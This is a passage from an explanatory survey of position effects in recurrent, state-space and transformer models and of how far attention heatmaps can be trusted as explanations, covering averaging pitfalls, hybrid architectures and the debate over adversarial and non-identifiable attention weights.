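To test whether left-to-right reading causes primacy, Salvatore, Wang and Zhang trained two other kinds of network on free recall. One was a recurrent network, which reads the list one item at a time and keeps a running summary. It recalled the start of the list almost perfectly and usually began with the first item. The other was T5, a transformer whose encoder, the half that reads the input, has no causal mask, so each item can attend to items both before and after it. T5 recalled items about equally well at every position and was about equally likely to begin with any of them. These results fit the idea that left-to-right reading favours the start, although the two networks differ in many other ways.

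The recurrent network can't be cited as proof that primacy can arise without attention, because the paper does not say whether that network had an attention mechanism. Two of the paper's three authors had included one in similar networks a few months earlier. In *Sequence-to-Sequence Models with Attention Mechanistically Map to the Architecture of Human Memory*, Salvatore and Zhang (2025) trained recurrent networks of different sizes to recall lists. Each network stored its state after every item, and an attention mechanism could access all the stored states during recall.

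Their networks learned to recall the list forwards from the first item, but how they did so depended on the size of their state. With a state of 32 numbers, training shifted most of the attention weight at the start of recall to the first item. With 128 numbers, the weight stayed on the last item, but recall still began with the first because the larger state had retained it. A reader who saw only the second network's heatmap would expect recall to begin at the end of the list.

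Removing the attention mechanism confirmed this. Networks with 32 numbers and no attention could barely do the task, while those with 128 numbers did about as well without attention as with it (p = 0.88). The networks were small and the lists short, but the result directly shows that two mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. Heatmaps also need careful reading, because the last stored state summarises the whole list, so weight on it isn't weight on the last word alone.

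### Position effects in state-space models

State-space models provide a cleaner test, because most of them have no softmax attention at all. Like older recurrent networks, they compress everything they have read into a state of fixed size. For each channel, which handles one number of the token's vector, the basic computation at token *t* is:

hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ, and yₜ = Cₜhₜ

Here x is the input, h the state and y the output. A determines how much of the old state is kept, B how much of the new token enters, and C what the channel reads out. In Mamba, the best-known design, all three depend on the input. An early token's contribution to the state is multiplied by every later A. If each step keeps 90% of the state, less than 0.003% of that contribution is left after 100 steps; at 99%, 37% is left. The formula therefore makes a recency effect easy to explain and a primacy effect surprising.

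Airlangga, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba*, found both effects in Falcon Mamba 7B. The model read between 8 and 128 short statements such as "Mike likes Sara" and then completed one of them. Accuracy was highest for statements at the start and end of the list. The dip in the middle was deeper when every statement used the same verb than when the verbs varied. Each position had only 50 test inputs, so individual points are noisy, but the U shape appeared across list lengths and in both versions of the task.

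The two ends again had different causes. Some channels kept most of their state for the whole input, and many of these were in a single layer. In the three layers with the most such channels, the researchers set A to zero in those channels while the model read the first statement. Recall of that statement dropped sharply, while doing the same to an equal number of random channels had little effect. The advantage at the end was easier to disrupt. Inserting random words between the list and the question lowered accuracy at every position, especially for recent statements. Starting one layer's state with random numbers instead of zeros improved recall in the middle, which flattened the curve even though the model has no attention weights to adjust.

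Other state-space models give different curves. Morita (2025), in *Emergence of the Primacy Effect in Structured State-Space Models*, trained a single layer of S4, an older design in which A, B and C do not depend on the input. The model read up to 256 numbers and then judged whether further numbers had been among them. Accuracy was highest for the first items, with no recency effect. Accuracy on the most recent items was worst when the question about them came immediately. An LSTM, an older recurrent network, had a flat curve. Mamba and a transformer answered everything correctly, so the test couldn't show whether they had a position effect.

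*Beyond Semantics* (Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues, 2025) compared four transformers with three state-space or recurrent models, using prompts of random tokens. One token recurred throughout the prompt and again at the end, and the researchers measured how much probability each model gave to the tokens that had followed the earlier occurrences. Mistral favoured late occurrences and Falcon-Mamba early ones, and no pattern reliably separated the transformers from the rest. RecurrentGemma showed the clearest U-shaped curve of the three non-transformers, but this can't count as evidence about attention-free models. *Beyond Semantics* discusses it as a model without explicit attention, whereas Google's paper, *RecurrentGemma* (2024), says that it combines recurrence with local attention, which covers a limited stretch of recent text.

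Their interventions are more useful for identifying the mechanisms. Induction heads look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to whatever followed it. In 13 of 16 comparisons, disabling these heads in the transformers weakened this kind of recall more than disabling random heads did. Falcon-Mamba has no attention heads, and channels of its running state support the copying instead. Removing the 10% of channels that mattered most by a gradient measure cut its recall signal by 90%, against 38.5% for random channels.

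### Whether Mamba has attention after all

There is a serious objection to calling Mamba attention-free. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, expanded the formula above step by step. The output at token *i* turns out to be a weighted sum of the inputs up to that token, and the weight on token *j* is:

αᵢⱼ = Cᵢ (Aᵢ × Aᵢ₋₁ × … × Aⱼ₊₁) Bⱼ

This is an exact rewriting of Mamba's central step. These weights form a matrix that depends on the input and has zeros for all later tokens, much like a causal attention matrix. Ali and colleagues drew heatmaps from it and found that they performed about as well as heatmaps from transformers of similar size in tests of explanations. On this view, Mamba has another kind of attention, so a U-shaped curve in Mamba doesn't show that position effects can arise without attention.

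Unlike a transformer's attention weights, Mamba's weights don't go through a softmax, so they needn't add up to 1, and they can be negative because B and C can be. If A is always 0.9 and B and C are 1, the third token's weights on the first three tokens are 0.81, 0.9 and 1, which add up to 2.71. More weight on one passage therefore doesn't have to mean less for the others. Mamba's weight on an early token is also multiplied by the A of every later token up to the current one, whereas a transformer head scores each earlier token directly. A Mamba layer also has roughly a thousand times as many of these weight matrices as a transformer layer, so showing them in a single picture requires far more averaging.

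Wolf, Zimerman and Ali (2024), in *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*, extended the matrix to more of Mamba's components and to several other designs. They count a layer as attention only if its weights depend on the input. Most earlier state-space models, including S4, don't meet this condition because their weights are the same for every text. Morita's primacy effect therefore occurred without attention, even by this broad definition.

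What the Mamba results imply for the explanation that "the model attends less to the middle" depends on what "attends" means. If it refers to softmax attention, Falcon Mamba shows that a U-shaped curve doesn't require it. If it refers to any input-dependent weighting of earlier tokens, the explanation can still hold, but a heatmap of softmax weights is no longer the right evidence for every model it covers. Under either meaning, the Mamba results don't establish what causes the dip in a transformer such as Llama, where softmax attention could still be the cause.

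## How an attention heatmap is made and what averaging hides

A single input to a transformer such as Llama produces far more attention weights than a picture can show. A heatmap therefore summarizes them, and the method of summarizing can determine which passage looks important.

### From one forward pass to one picture

The analyst runs the model once over the input (a forward pass) and keeps the matrix of attention weights from every head in every layer. Each row belongs to the attending (query) token and each column to a token that receives weight. A model with 1,024 heads would produce 8.9 billion weights for one of the 20-document inputs in the 2023 experiments, which are about 2,950 tokens long. The causal mask sets almost half of these weights to zero.

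The analyst then picks a query token. The last token of the prompt is a natural choice, because the model predicts the first token of its answer from that token's vector. However, attention heads in an earlier layer may already have moved information from the evidence to the question's tokens, and the last token's row wouldn't show that. If the answer has several tokens, each has its own row too.

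Averaging over all query tokens looks more thorough, but it favours the start of the input. Take a head that spreads its weight evenly over every token the mask allows, in an input of 1,000 tokens. The first token receives weight in all 1,000 rows and the last token in only one. The average weight on token *j* is:

(1/1000) × (1/j + 1/(j+1) + … + 1/1000)

This gives 0.0075 for the first token, 0.0007 for the 500th and 0.000001 for the last. The picture would suggest that the head strongly prefers tokens near the start, although it has no preference.

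To compare documents, the analyst also has to combine the weights on each document's tokens into a single number. This invented example shows three ways to do that.

| Document | Tokens | Weights | Sum | Mean | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short distractor | 50 | 0.002 each | 0.10 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Long distractor | 400 | 0.0005 each | 0.20 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| Evidence | 100 | 0.05 on one token, 0.0001 on each of the rest | 0.06 | 0.0006 | 0.05 |

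The long distractor has the highest sum, the short distractor has the highest mean, and the evidence has the largest single weight. Summing favours long documents, while averaging lowers the score of a passage in which only one word matters, so the choice matters when a heatmap compares different documents in one input. If the experimenter moves the same evidence from place to place, its length stays constant, so the sum and the mean give curves of the same shape.

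*On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) describes how Alibaba's Qwen team trained a small component to predict which blocks of text would receive attention. The team summed the attention weights over heads, rescaled them to add up to 1, and took the largest weight in each block so that strong signals from single tokens would not be diluted.

Anyone making a heatmap has to decide separately whether to include attention to the first token. Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, measured attention in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, on 10,000 sentences from Wikipedia. On average, 57% of the attention went to the first token of the sentence, and some heads gave it more than 97%. Vig and Belinkov excluded this attention as uninformative, because it seemed to go to the first token by default when no relevant token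 was available.

Leaving out the first token changes what the remaining numbers mean. One set of the heatmaps shows the share of attention that comes from each part of speech. With the first token included, every row of attention weights adds up to 1, so each part of speech's share would equal its frequency. Without the first token, the share also depends on how little of those words' attention goes to the first token.

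The last step is choosing the colour scale. If the scale runs from zero to the largest weight and the first token has a weight of 0.60, passages with weights of 0.01 and 0.001 look equally blank, although one has ten times the weight of the other. Vig and Belinkov used a different scale for each part of speech, as they noted under the pictures, so the same colour stands for different shares of attention in neighbouring panels. Heatmaps that compare evidence at the start with evidence in the middle need a shared scale.

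### One head in eight

Averaging over heads can hide the most. Suppose a layer has eight heads and only one of them attends to the evidence.

| | Evidence | First token | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| One head | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Each of the other seven | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| **Average of all eight** | 0.11 | 0.79 | 0.10 |

A heatmap of the average suggests that the layer gave the evidence little attention, although one head attended to it strongly. The average would be the same if all eight heads had given the evidence 0.11. The two cases differ in their effect because a layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so one head can pass the evidence on even when the other seven attend elsewhere.

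Dropping the first token doesn't solve the problem, because the result depends on the order of the steps. If the analyst averages the heads, then drops the first token and rescales what is left, the evidence gets 53% of the remaining attention. If the analyst drops the token and rescales each head before averaging, the evidence gets 19%.

Averaging can also create a position effect that the important head doesn't have. Suppose seven of the heads give slightly more weight to recent text, so each gives the evidence 0.10 when it is at the end of the input and 0.01 when it is in the middle. The eighth head, which finds the evidence, gives it 0.80 in both places. The average falls from 0.19 at the end to 0.11 in the middle, so a plot would show less attention to the middle even though the eighth head works equally well there. Averaging can hide a real failure too. If the eighth head's weight fell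 to 0.40 in the middle and each of the others rose to 0.07, the average would still be 0.11.

The problem grows with the number of heads. In a model with 1,024 heads, if ten gave the evidence 0.80 of their attention and the rest gave it 0.01, the average would be 0.018, compared with 0.010 if every head gave it 0.01.

The proportions in the example are realistic. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a significant majority of heads attend mainly to the first token or to their own position. *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (2025) studied vectors added inside a model to make it perform a task. It compared the heads that used these vectors most with heads chosen at random. In every model, the random heads put much of their weight on the first token, while the selected heads put more on the last few tokens, near the added vector. Vig and Belinkov found a GPT-2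 head that put 43% of its attention on nouns, compared with an average of 21% across all heads.

Models that combine images and text show a similar concentration. *RECAP* (2026) measured how much each head contributed to returning to the image during reasoning. In every model tested, the top ten heads made up at most 4% of all heads but accounted for at least 53% of the measured signal.

Averaging over examples protects against the quirks of one prompt, which is why *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* repeated its measurement on a whole test set, dividing each prompt's positions into bins before averaging. But averaging also hides differences between examples. A head that gives the evidence 0.80 of its attention on half the questions and none on the rest has the same average as one that always gives it 0.40, though only the first head might explain why some answers are wrong.

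An analyst can show a few heads instead of averaging, but the result then depends on how the heads are chosen. *Shaping Schema via Language Representation as the Next Frontier for LLM Intelligence* (2026) examined how the language of a task changes the processing in Qwen3-32B. It picked three layers and, in each, the heads whose attention matrices had the highest, median and lowest variance. Every row of such a matrix adds up to 1, so the variance depends only on how concentrated the weights are. A head that always put all its weight on the first token would have the highest possible variance, although the paper treats high variance as a typical sign of attention to key tokens. The paper also selected the heads separately for each language, so two heatmaps placed side by side may show different heads.

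### Ways of drawing the weights

The most direct view is a single head's attention matrix, with one coloured cell for each pair of tokens. A vertical stripe means that many tokens attend to the same token. A diagonal stripe means that tokens attend to themselves or to a token a fixed distance before them.

*A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (Vig, 2019) presents BertViz, an open-source tool that builds on earlier work by Jones. BertViz can instead draw lines between two copies of the text. The colour of a line identifies the head, and its thickness shows the attention weight. In one GPT-2 head, thick lines ran from "She" to "nurse" and from "He" to "doctor", which suggested to Vig that the model might encode a gender bias.

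BertViz also has a model-wide grid, in which each row is a layer, each column is a head, and each cell is a thumbnail of that head's pattern. BERT-Large, with 24 layers of 16 heads, needs 384 thumbnails for one input. A third view shows the numbers in the query and key vectors. Vig used this view to explain why another GPT-2 head's weights faded with distance. The query vectors were nearly the same at every token except the first, so the weights depended little on the text. A reader can't tell from an ordinary heatmap of one input whether a head gives nearby tokens more weight because of their position or because of the text there.

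*AttViz* (2020) offers four ways of aggregating attention weights and can show how widely they vary around a token as well as their average. *AttentionViz* (2023) displays all 144 heads of a model together, but draws each one as a cloud of points, with queries and keys in the same space. Current models have too many heads for anyone to look through, so *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) uses software to group recurring patterns. The older tools are still in use, and Roitman recommends plotting each head with BertViz.

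Researchers who study position effects often want one value per document, shown as a row of bars or coloured cells in input order. Hsieh and colleagues' U-shaped plot of averaged attention is one example. This view is the easiest to compare with a position curve, but it is also the furthest from the original matrices because it usually combines tokens, heads, layers and examples.

### Sensible-looking heatmaps

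Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019), in *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, asked people to judge the heatmaps of a model that read a sentence and predicted how one person or thing in it felt about another. The model was a recurrent network with a single set of attention weights per sentence, so nobody had to choose a head or a layer. One version learned its attention weights only from the prediction task. For the other, the researchers also trained the weights to match the words that annotators had marked as the reason for the sentiment label.

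The researchers chose 200 news sentences that both versions had classified correctly and showed crowd workers the two heatmaps for each. In about 700 judgments, the workers called the ordinary attention a sensible explanation 87.9% of the time and the attention trained on human reasons 93.3% of the time. They preferred the trained version in 34.7% of comparisons and the ordinary one in 18.0%, and the rest were draws.

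To test faithfulness, the researchers masked each word in turn to find the one whose removal lowered the model's confidence most. They then went down the list of words from the highest attention weight to the lowest until they reached that word. With the trained attention, this took an average of 17 words. The words ranked above it held 69% of the attention, compared with about half expected from a random ranking. So the heatmaps that people found sensible 93.3% of the time were worse than chance at identifying the word the model relied on most.

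The mismatch did not appear in a second collection, about whether one thing helps or harms another. There, training on human reasons reduced the search for the most influential word from more than eight words to between two and three. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the annotations explain the difference, because those in the news collection were longer and included words the model didn't need. The test looks only for the single most influential word, though an answer may depend on several.

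A transformer gives the analyst more opportunities to find a convincing picture, because with hundreds of heads to search, some will probably look meaningful on any given input. In Vig and Belinkov's study, the GPT-2 head whose attention best matched grammatical relations, such as the link between a verb and its object, attended to the previous token, and its pattern hardly varied from one text to another. The match was good because 42% of neighbouring words in the study's sentences were grammatically related. A reader shown a few well-chosen sentences could easily conclude that the head analyses grammar.

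### Weights that software never stores

Fast attention software makes attention weights harder to extract without changing what the model computes. FlashAttention, the best-known example, processes the keys and values in blocks, using a running maximum and total to correct the softmax. It never writes the full attention matrix to memory, so an analyst has to either switch to a slower implementation or recompute the weights from saved queries and keys.

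For an input of 128,000 tokens, one head's attention matrix would take about 33 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. One row from each of 1,024 heads would take about a quarter of a gigabyte in total. Researchers studying long inputs can therefore save the rows for a few query tokens, but they have to choose those tokens before seeing the other rows.

### Layers with restricted attention or none

Qwen3.5 is one of several recent models that don't use full softmax attention in every layer. The layer counts below, for six models from 2026, come from Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, a catalogue of open models. They exclude layers that process each token separately.

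| Model | Full softmax attention | Restricted softmax attention | No softmax attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.1 30B | 64 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 8 | 40 (nearby tokens only) | 0 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 12 | 0 | 48 |
| Kimi K3 | 24 | 0 | 69 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 0 | 24 (selected tokens) | 69 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 0 | 12 (selected blocks) | 36 |

The *Kimi K3* model card on Hugging Face confirms the figures for that model. Standard heatmaps still cover every attention layer of Granite 4.1, but the other designs each need a different approach.

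In Gemma 4, only 8 of 48 layers can give weight to distant evidence, because the others use a sliding window that covers only recent tokens. If each of the eight gives the evidence a weight of 0.12, the average over all layers is 0.02. All 48 layers can give weight to evidence close to the question, so averaging over layers favours the end of the input.

Sparse attention adds a selection step. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, a learned selector in K3.1 Pro chooses up to 2,048 token positions for each query, and the 24 sparse layers attend only to those. Even the 20-document test is longer than that, so a zero in the heatmap may mean that the selector left the evidence out and the heads never scored it. If evidence in the middle gets no weight in such a model, the selector may be at fault, but a plot of attention weights doesn't show the selector's scores.

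In Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the layers in the last column are Gated DeltaNet layers, the same kind as in Qwen3.5. Each keeps a memory matrix S and updates it at every token *t*:

Sₜ = αₜ (I − βₜ kₜ kₜᵀ) Sₜ₋₁ + βₜ kₜ vₜᵀ

Here k and v are the token's key and value, I is the identity matrix, α sets how much of the old memory is kept, and β sets how strongly the new token overwrites it. The layer produces its output by reading the memory with the current query. Expanding the formula, as Ali and colleagues did for Mamba, gives an implicit weight for every earlier token.

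These weights depend on the tokens in between. The term in brackets erases what the memory holds under the new key before the new value goes in. If a later token has the same key and β is close to 1, almost nothing of the earlier token's value remains. A softmax head would give two tokens with the same key equal weight, apart from any effect of position. Putting implicit weights and softmax weights on one colour scale would therefore mix different quantities.

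Some designs don't have just one attention matrix per head and layer. The *Kwai Summary Attention V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes Hymba, which runs attention heads and state-space heads side by side in the same layer. GLM-5.4, released in November 2026, runs 28 of its 78 layers twice, so each head in those layers produces two sets of weights for the same token.

A heatmap can thus leave out most of a model's layers, including ones the model depends on. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that removing the linear-attention layers, which don't use softmax, from Qwen3.5 raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, more than 35,000-fold. Removing the softmax-attention layers raised it about 82-fold. The comparison is uneven because the model has three times as many linear layers.

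In hybrid models, the full-attention layers may matter more for finding evidence far back in the input. In *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*, Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained small models that alternated full-attention layers with more efficient ones, then limited one kind of layer at a time to about 2,048 tokens. Limiting full attention sharply worsened a measure of long-text prediction. Limiting the efficient layers changed it little, even when those layers could in principle carry information from any distance. In a separate test, they trained probes to identify a fact hidden in a long text. The probes' accuracy rose almost only at full-attention layers in the middle of the network.

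Heatmaps of a hybrid model's full-attention layers may therefore still cover most of its long-range retrieval. But the tested models had only about 217 million parameters and used full attention in half their layers, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses full attention in about a quarter.

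## Whether different attention weights can give the same answer

A heatmap can show the right head and query token and still fail to explain an answer. If very different weights would have led the model to the same answer, it is hard to call the actual weights the reason for it. Researchers have argued since 2019 about how often this happens. They ran most of their experiments on small recurrent networks that sort texts into a few classes and have a single attention layer, so the results don't automatically apply to large language models.

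In a classifier of this kind, a recurrent encoder reads the text in both directions and produces a vector h for each word. The attention layer gives each word a weight α and adds up the weighted vectors:

c = α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + αₙhₙ

A final layer turns c into a probability for each class.

### Agreement with other measures of importance

If attention weights are faithful, they should rank words in roughly the same order as other measures of importance. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, checked this with two such measures. The gradient shows how strongly the prediction responds to a small change in a word's input while the attention weights stay fixed. The leave-one-out score is the change in the prediction when the word is missing. They measured that change as the total variation distance between the class probabilities before and after, p and q:

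TVD(p, q) = ½ (|p₁ − q₁| + |p₂ − q₂| + …)

If the probability that a review is negative falls from 0.99 to 0.98, the probability that it is positive rises from 0.01 to 0.02, and the distance is 0.01.

They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Without ties, a τ of 0.4 means the rankings agree on 70% of pairs, and a τ of 0.1 means they agree on 55%. The table shows the average τ between attention and each measure, with a range where the two classes differ.

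| Dataset | Gradient, recurrent encoder | Gradient, averaging encoder | Leave-one-out, recurrent encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST (sentences from film reviews) | 0.38–0.40 | 0.69 | 0.33–0.34 |
| IMDb (whole film reviews) | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.30–0.31 |
| 20 Newsgroups (hockey or baseball) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.05–0.14 |
| Diabetes (hospital discharge notes) | 0.38–0.47 | 0.68 | 0.38–0.44 |

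The recurrent encoder seems to be the main problem. The averaging encoder processes each word separately, so a word's vector holds information about that word only. With this encoder, τ was at least 0.65 on all seven two-class datasets. With the recurrent encoder, any word in the text may have influenced the vectors that the attention layer weights, but the heatmap assigns each vector's weight to the original word at that position.

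One reply is that a long text contains many irrelevant words in more or less arbitrary order, which lowers τ whatever the method. Jain and Wallace answered that the same noise would affect gradients and leave-one-out scores, yet the average correlation between those two measures was more than 0.2 higher than attention's correlation with either. They didn't treat either measure as the truth, and they admitted that nobody can say exactly how high the correlation should be.

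Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) found this part of the work convincing in *Attention is not not Explanation*, the best-known response. One of their tests suggests why the 20 Newsgroups results were so poor. They retrained the classifiers with equal weights on all words and compared F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. On 20 Newsgroups, F1 fell only from 0.942 to 0.934. A classifier that performs almost as well with equal weights is a poor test of whether attention explains anything, so they dropped both news datasets from their later experiments.

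### Shuffled, adversarial and erased weights

Jain and Wallace's second test changed the weights and left everything else alone. For each text, they shuffled the weights among the words 100 times and took the median change in the prediction. They also searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the originals but keep the prediction almost the same (within 0.01 for classification). They measured the difference between two sets of weights, α and β, as the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

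JSD(α, β) = ½ KL(α ‖ m) + ½ KL(β ‖ m)

Here m is the average of α and β, and KL(α ‖ m) is the sum of αᵢ ln(αᵢ / mᵢ) over all words. The result is 0 for identical weights and ln 2, about 0.69, for weights that fall on entirely different words. For a two-word text, changing the weights from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.1 and 0.9 gives 0.37.

"Attention is not Explanation" gives the example of a film review that calls the film a waste of time. The model scores the review 0.01, where 0 is negative and 1 is positive, and the original attention weights highlight "waste". The paper then searches for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the originals while barely changing the score. The ones it finds for this review highlight "was" instead, and the score is still 0.01. Only the heatmap of the original weights looks sensible to a reader. Shuffling the original weights at random changed the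 score by a median of 0.006. For many texts, the search found weights close to the maximum possible divergence from the originals.

However, a score that close to 0 is hard to change. The final layer adds everything up into one number and maps it to the range from 0 to 1, and any number below about −3.9 gives a score under 0.02. Very different values of c can therefore give nearly the same prediction. The test shows that the decision was insensitive to the weights, but not that the attention layer's output stayed the same.

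When the model predicted diabetes from a patient's discharge note, though, changing the attention weights often did change the prediction. Jain and Wallace suspected that a few words in those notes are enough to show whether the patient has diabetes, so the model has to attend to them.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested a weaker claim, that the weights reflect the importance of the vectors entering the attention layer, whichever words those vectors describe. Their main model classified questions by topic and reviews by rating, with a final attention layer over whole sentences. They set the highest weight to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1, and ran the final layer again. This changed the decision for 9.2% of questions from Yahoo Answers, 14.4% of IMDb reviews, 10.3% of Amazon reviews and 10.4% of Yelp reviews. The model therefore reached the same decision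 roughly nine times out of ten without the sentence it had weighted most, even though the layer typically covered ten sentences or fewer.

Different attention weights may give the same answer partly for the harmless reason that the input repeats information. A question about sport, for example, can mention sport in several sentences, any of which would be enough to identify the topic. Erasing the highest weight still changed the decision more often than erasing a random one. In the Yahoo data, erasing the highest weight was the only one of the two that changed the decision in 8.7% of cases, compared with 1.3% for erasing a random weight.

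Serrano and Smith erased attention weights one after another until the model's decision changed. Ranking the sentences or words by gradient usually required fewer erasures than ranking them by weight. In every model with an encoder, the gradient ranking needed fewer erasures at least 1.6 times as often as the weight ranking did. In models without an encoder, the weight ranking needed about as many erasures as the gradient ranking, or fewer, which again suggests that the difference comes from the mixing of information before the attention layer.

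### Whether swapped weights describe a rival model

Wiegreffe and Pinter objected to how Jain and Wallace found their alternative weights. A trained attention layer computes its weights from the text, and its parameters are trained together with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace detached the weights from that layer and searched for new ones separately for every text. They had not shown that any single model would produce those weights across a whole dataset. The search was also easy, because an average IMDb review has 179 weights to adjust and the output is a single number. Jain and Wallace had partly conceded the objection, noting that the attention layer might be unlikely to produce the alternative weights.

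Wiegreffe and Pinter also object on logical grounds. They regard attention as *an* explanation of a decision, and a second explanation doesn't make the first false. This objection is persuasive if an explanation only has to be plausible, but less so if it has to be faithful, because the model made its decision in one particular way and the heatmap is supposed to reflect it.

Wiegreffe and Pinter ran three other tests besides the one with equal weights. In one, they trained eight models from different random starting values to see how much the attention weights vary without adversarial training. The weights varied little on SST, but for discharge notes of patients without diabetes they varied so much that Jain and Wallace's adversarial weights no longer looked unusual.

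They then trained complete adversarial models, which were meant to copy the original model's predictions while using different weights. For each text, training minimised:

TVD(new predictions, original predictions) − λ KL(new weights ‖ original weights)

A larger λ gives more importance to making the weights differ from the original model's. Finally, they gave weights from the original and adversarial models to a simpler network that processes each word without seeing its neighbours and has to use the weights it receives. If the weights mark informative words, this network should do well. The table gives F1 scores, with λ set to 0.001 for the adversarial model.

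| Dataset | Original model | Equal weights | Adversary | Simple network with original weights | Simple network with adversary's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.690 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.938 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.815 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.905 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

On IMDb, an adversarial model classified reviews as well as the original did, even though its attention weights had an average divergence of 0.615 from the original's, which is close to the maximum. On Diabetes, an adversary with a similar divergence scored 8.5 F1 points lower than the original, but one with a divergence of 0.41 scored no lower. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention weights are easy to manipulate on most of these datasets, but that searching for alternative weights separately for each text had exaggerated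 how easy it is.

The last column is their best evidence that ordinary attention learns something real. On SST and IMDb, the simple network scored lower with the adversary's weights than with equal weights, which gave 0.812 and 0.863. (Anemia is an exception, which they attribute partly to its large share of positive cases.) But the adversary itself did well with those weights, presumably because its encoder had moved information from the informative words to the words it attended to. If so, its weights correctly show which vectors the model used, and are misleading only if read as a list of important words.

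### Later tests of faithfulness

A high weight can also fall on an input that counts against the model's decision. Yibing Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, removed or masked the input with the highest weight and checked whether the model's confidence fell. If it rose, the input had been lowering the model's confidence, and a reader who took the high weight as a sign of support would be mistaken. Liu and colleagues compared nine explanation methods on six tasks, and raw attention was among the worst. Multiplying each weight by its gradient helped a great deal. Their models included two transformers that answer questions about images, so the problem is not confined to recurrent networks.

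Attention weights are never negative, so they can't show whether a token pushes the model toward an answer or away from it. This matters for long inputs because a distractor may get a high weight and push the model away from the right answer, yet look just like useful evidence in a heatmap.

In *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, Bingyang Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022) partly defended the use of attention weights as explanations. They used mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For each text, they ranked the vectors entering the attention layer by attention weight. They then pooled vectors of the same rank across all texts and estimated the mutual information between each pool and the model's output. With a recurrent encoder and additive attention, an older design in which a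 small network computes the scores, higher-ranked vectors consistently had higher mutual information with the output.

The defence is weaker for transformers. They use scaled dot-product attention, which followed mutual information less closely, although the researchers tested it only as a single layer in small classifiers. The ranking also became unreliable when weights were close together, as most are in a long input. As with probes, a vector can also contain information about the output that the final layer doesn't use.

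### Different weights with exactly the same output

In the classifier experiments, the predictions were only nearly the same. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, proved that a transformer head can give exactly the same output with different weights. Its output is AV, where A is the matrix of attention weights for n tokens and V holds their value vectors, each with d numbers. Suppose there is a matrix N, not all zeros, for which NV = 0. Then:

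(A + N)V = AV + NV = AV

Each row of N contains n changes, one for each token's weight, and NV = 0 places d conditions on them. If n is larger than d, there are more unknowns than conditions, so a nonzero solution must exist. The new weights must also add up to 1, so the changes in each row must add up to 0. This adds one more condition, so a nonzero solution is guaranteed if n is larger than d + 1. The new weights also can't be negative. Softmax weights are always above zero, so they stay positive after adding any such N that is small enough.

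This invented example has four tokens and value vectors of two numbers.

| Token | Value | Original weight | N | Original weight + 0.3 × N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 0.1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 3 | (1, 1) | 0.4 | −1 | 0.1 |
| 4 | (0, 0) | 0.4 | −1 | 0.1 |

Both sets of weights give the output (0.5, 0.5). A heatmap would highlight tokens 3 and 4 for the first set and tokens 1 and 2 for the second. The output matrix and all later layers receive the same numbers in both cases, so the model's answer must be the same.

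Long inputs easily meet this condition. Value vectors in Llama-3.1 8B have 128 numbers, so at the last token of a 2,950-token input, each head's weights can change in at least 2,821 independent directions without affecting its output. With a causal mask, the argument applies to every token after the 129th, because the first 129 have too few tokens to attend to.

But the proof guarantees only that some change is possible, and that change may be tiny. If almost all the weight is on one token, the other weights are so close to zero that they can hardly go down. Lowering the weight on the evidence also requires other tokens to supply exactly what is lost. In the example they can, because the first two value vectors add up to the third. When the evidence is a random identifier that appears nowhere else, it may be impossible to lower its weight by much.

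Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, raised a further objection. A head computes its weights from queries and keys, and short queries and keys can't produce every possible matrix of weights. They trained a small transformer with keys of 64 numbers. For each IMDb review in a set ranging from 66 to 128 tokens, they constructed 1,000 alternative matrices that met all of Brunner and colleagues' conditions, but keys of 64 numbers couldn't have produced any of them.

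This doesn't prove that no alternative is reachable, and Bhardwaj and colleagues still consider the weights prone to being non-unique. But a rough count supports them on the narrower point. If the keys and values stay fixed, a query has 64 numbers to adjust, and keeping the output the same imposes 64 conditions, so the query usually can't change gradually without changing the output. Like Wiegreffe and Pinter, they object that weights that would give the same output in theory are not necessarily weights the model could have used.

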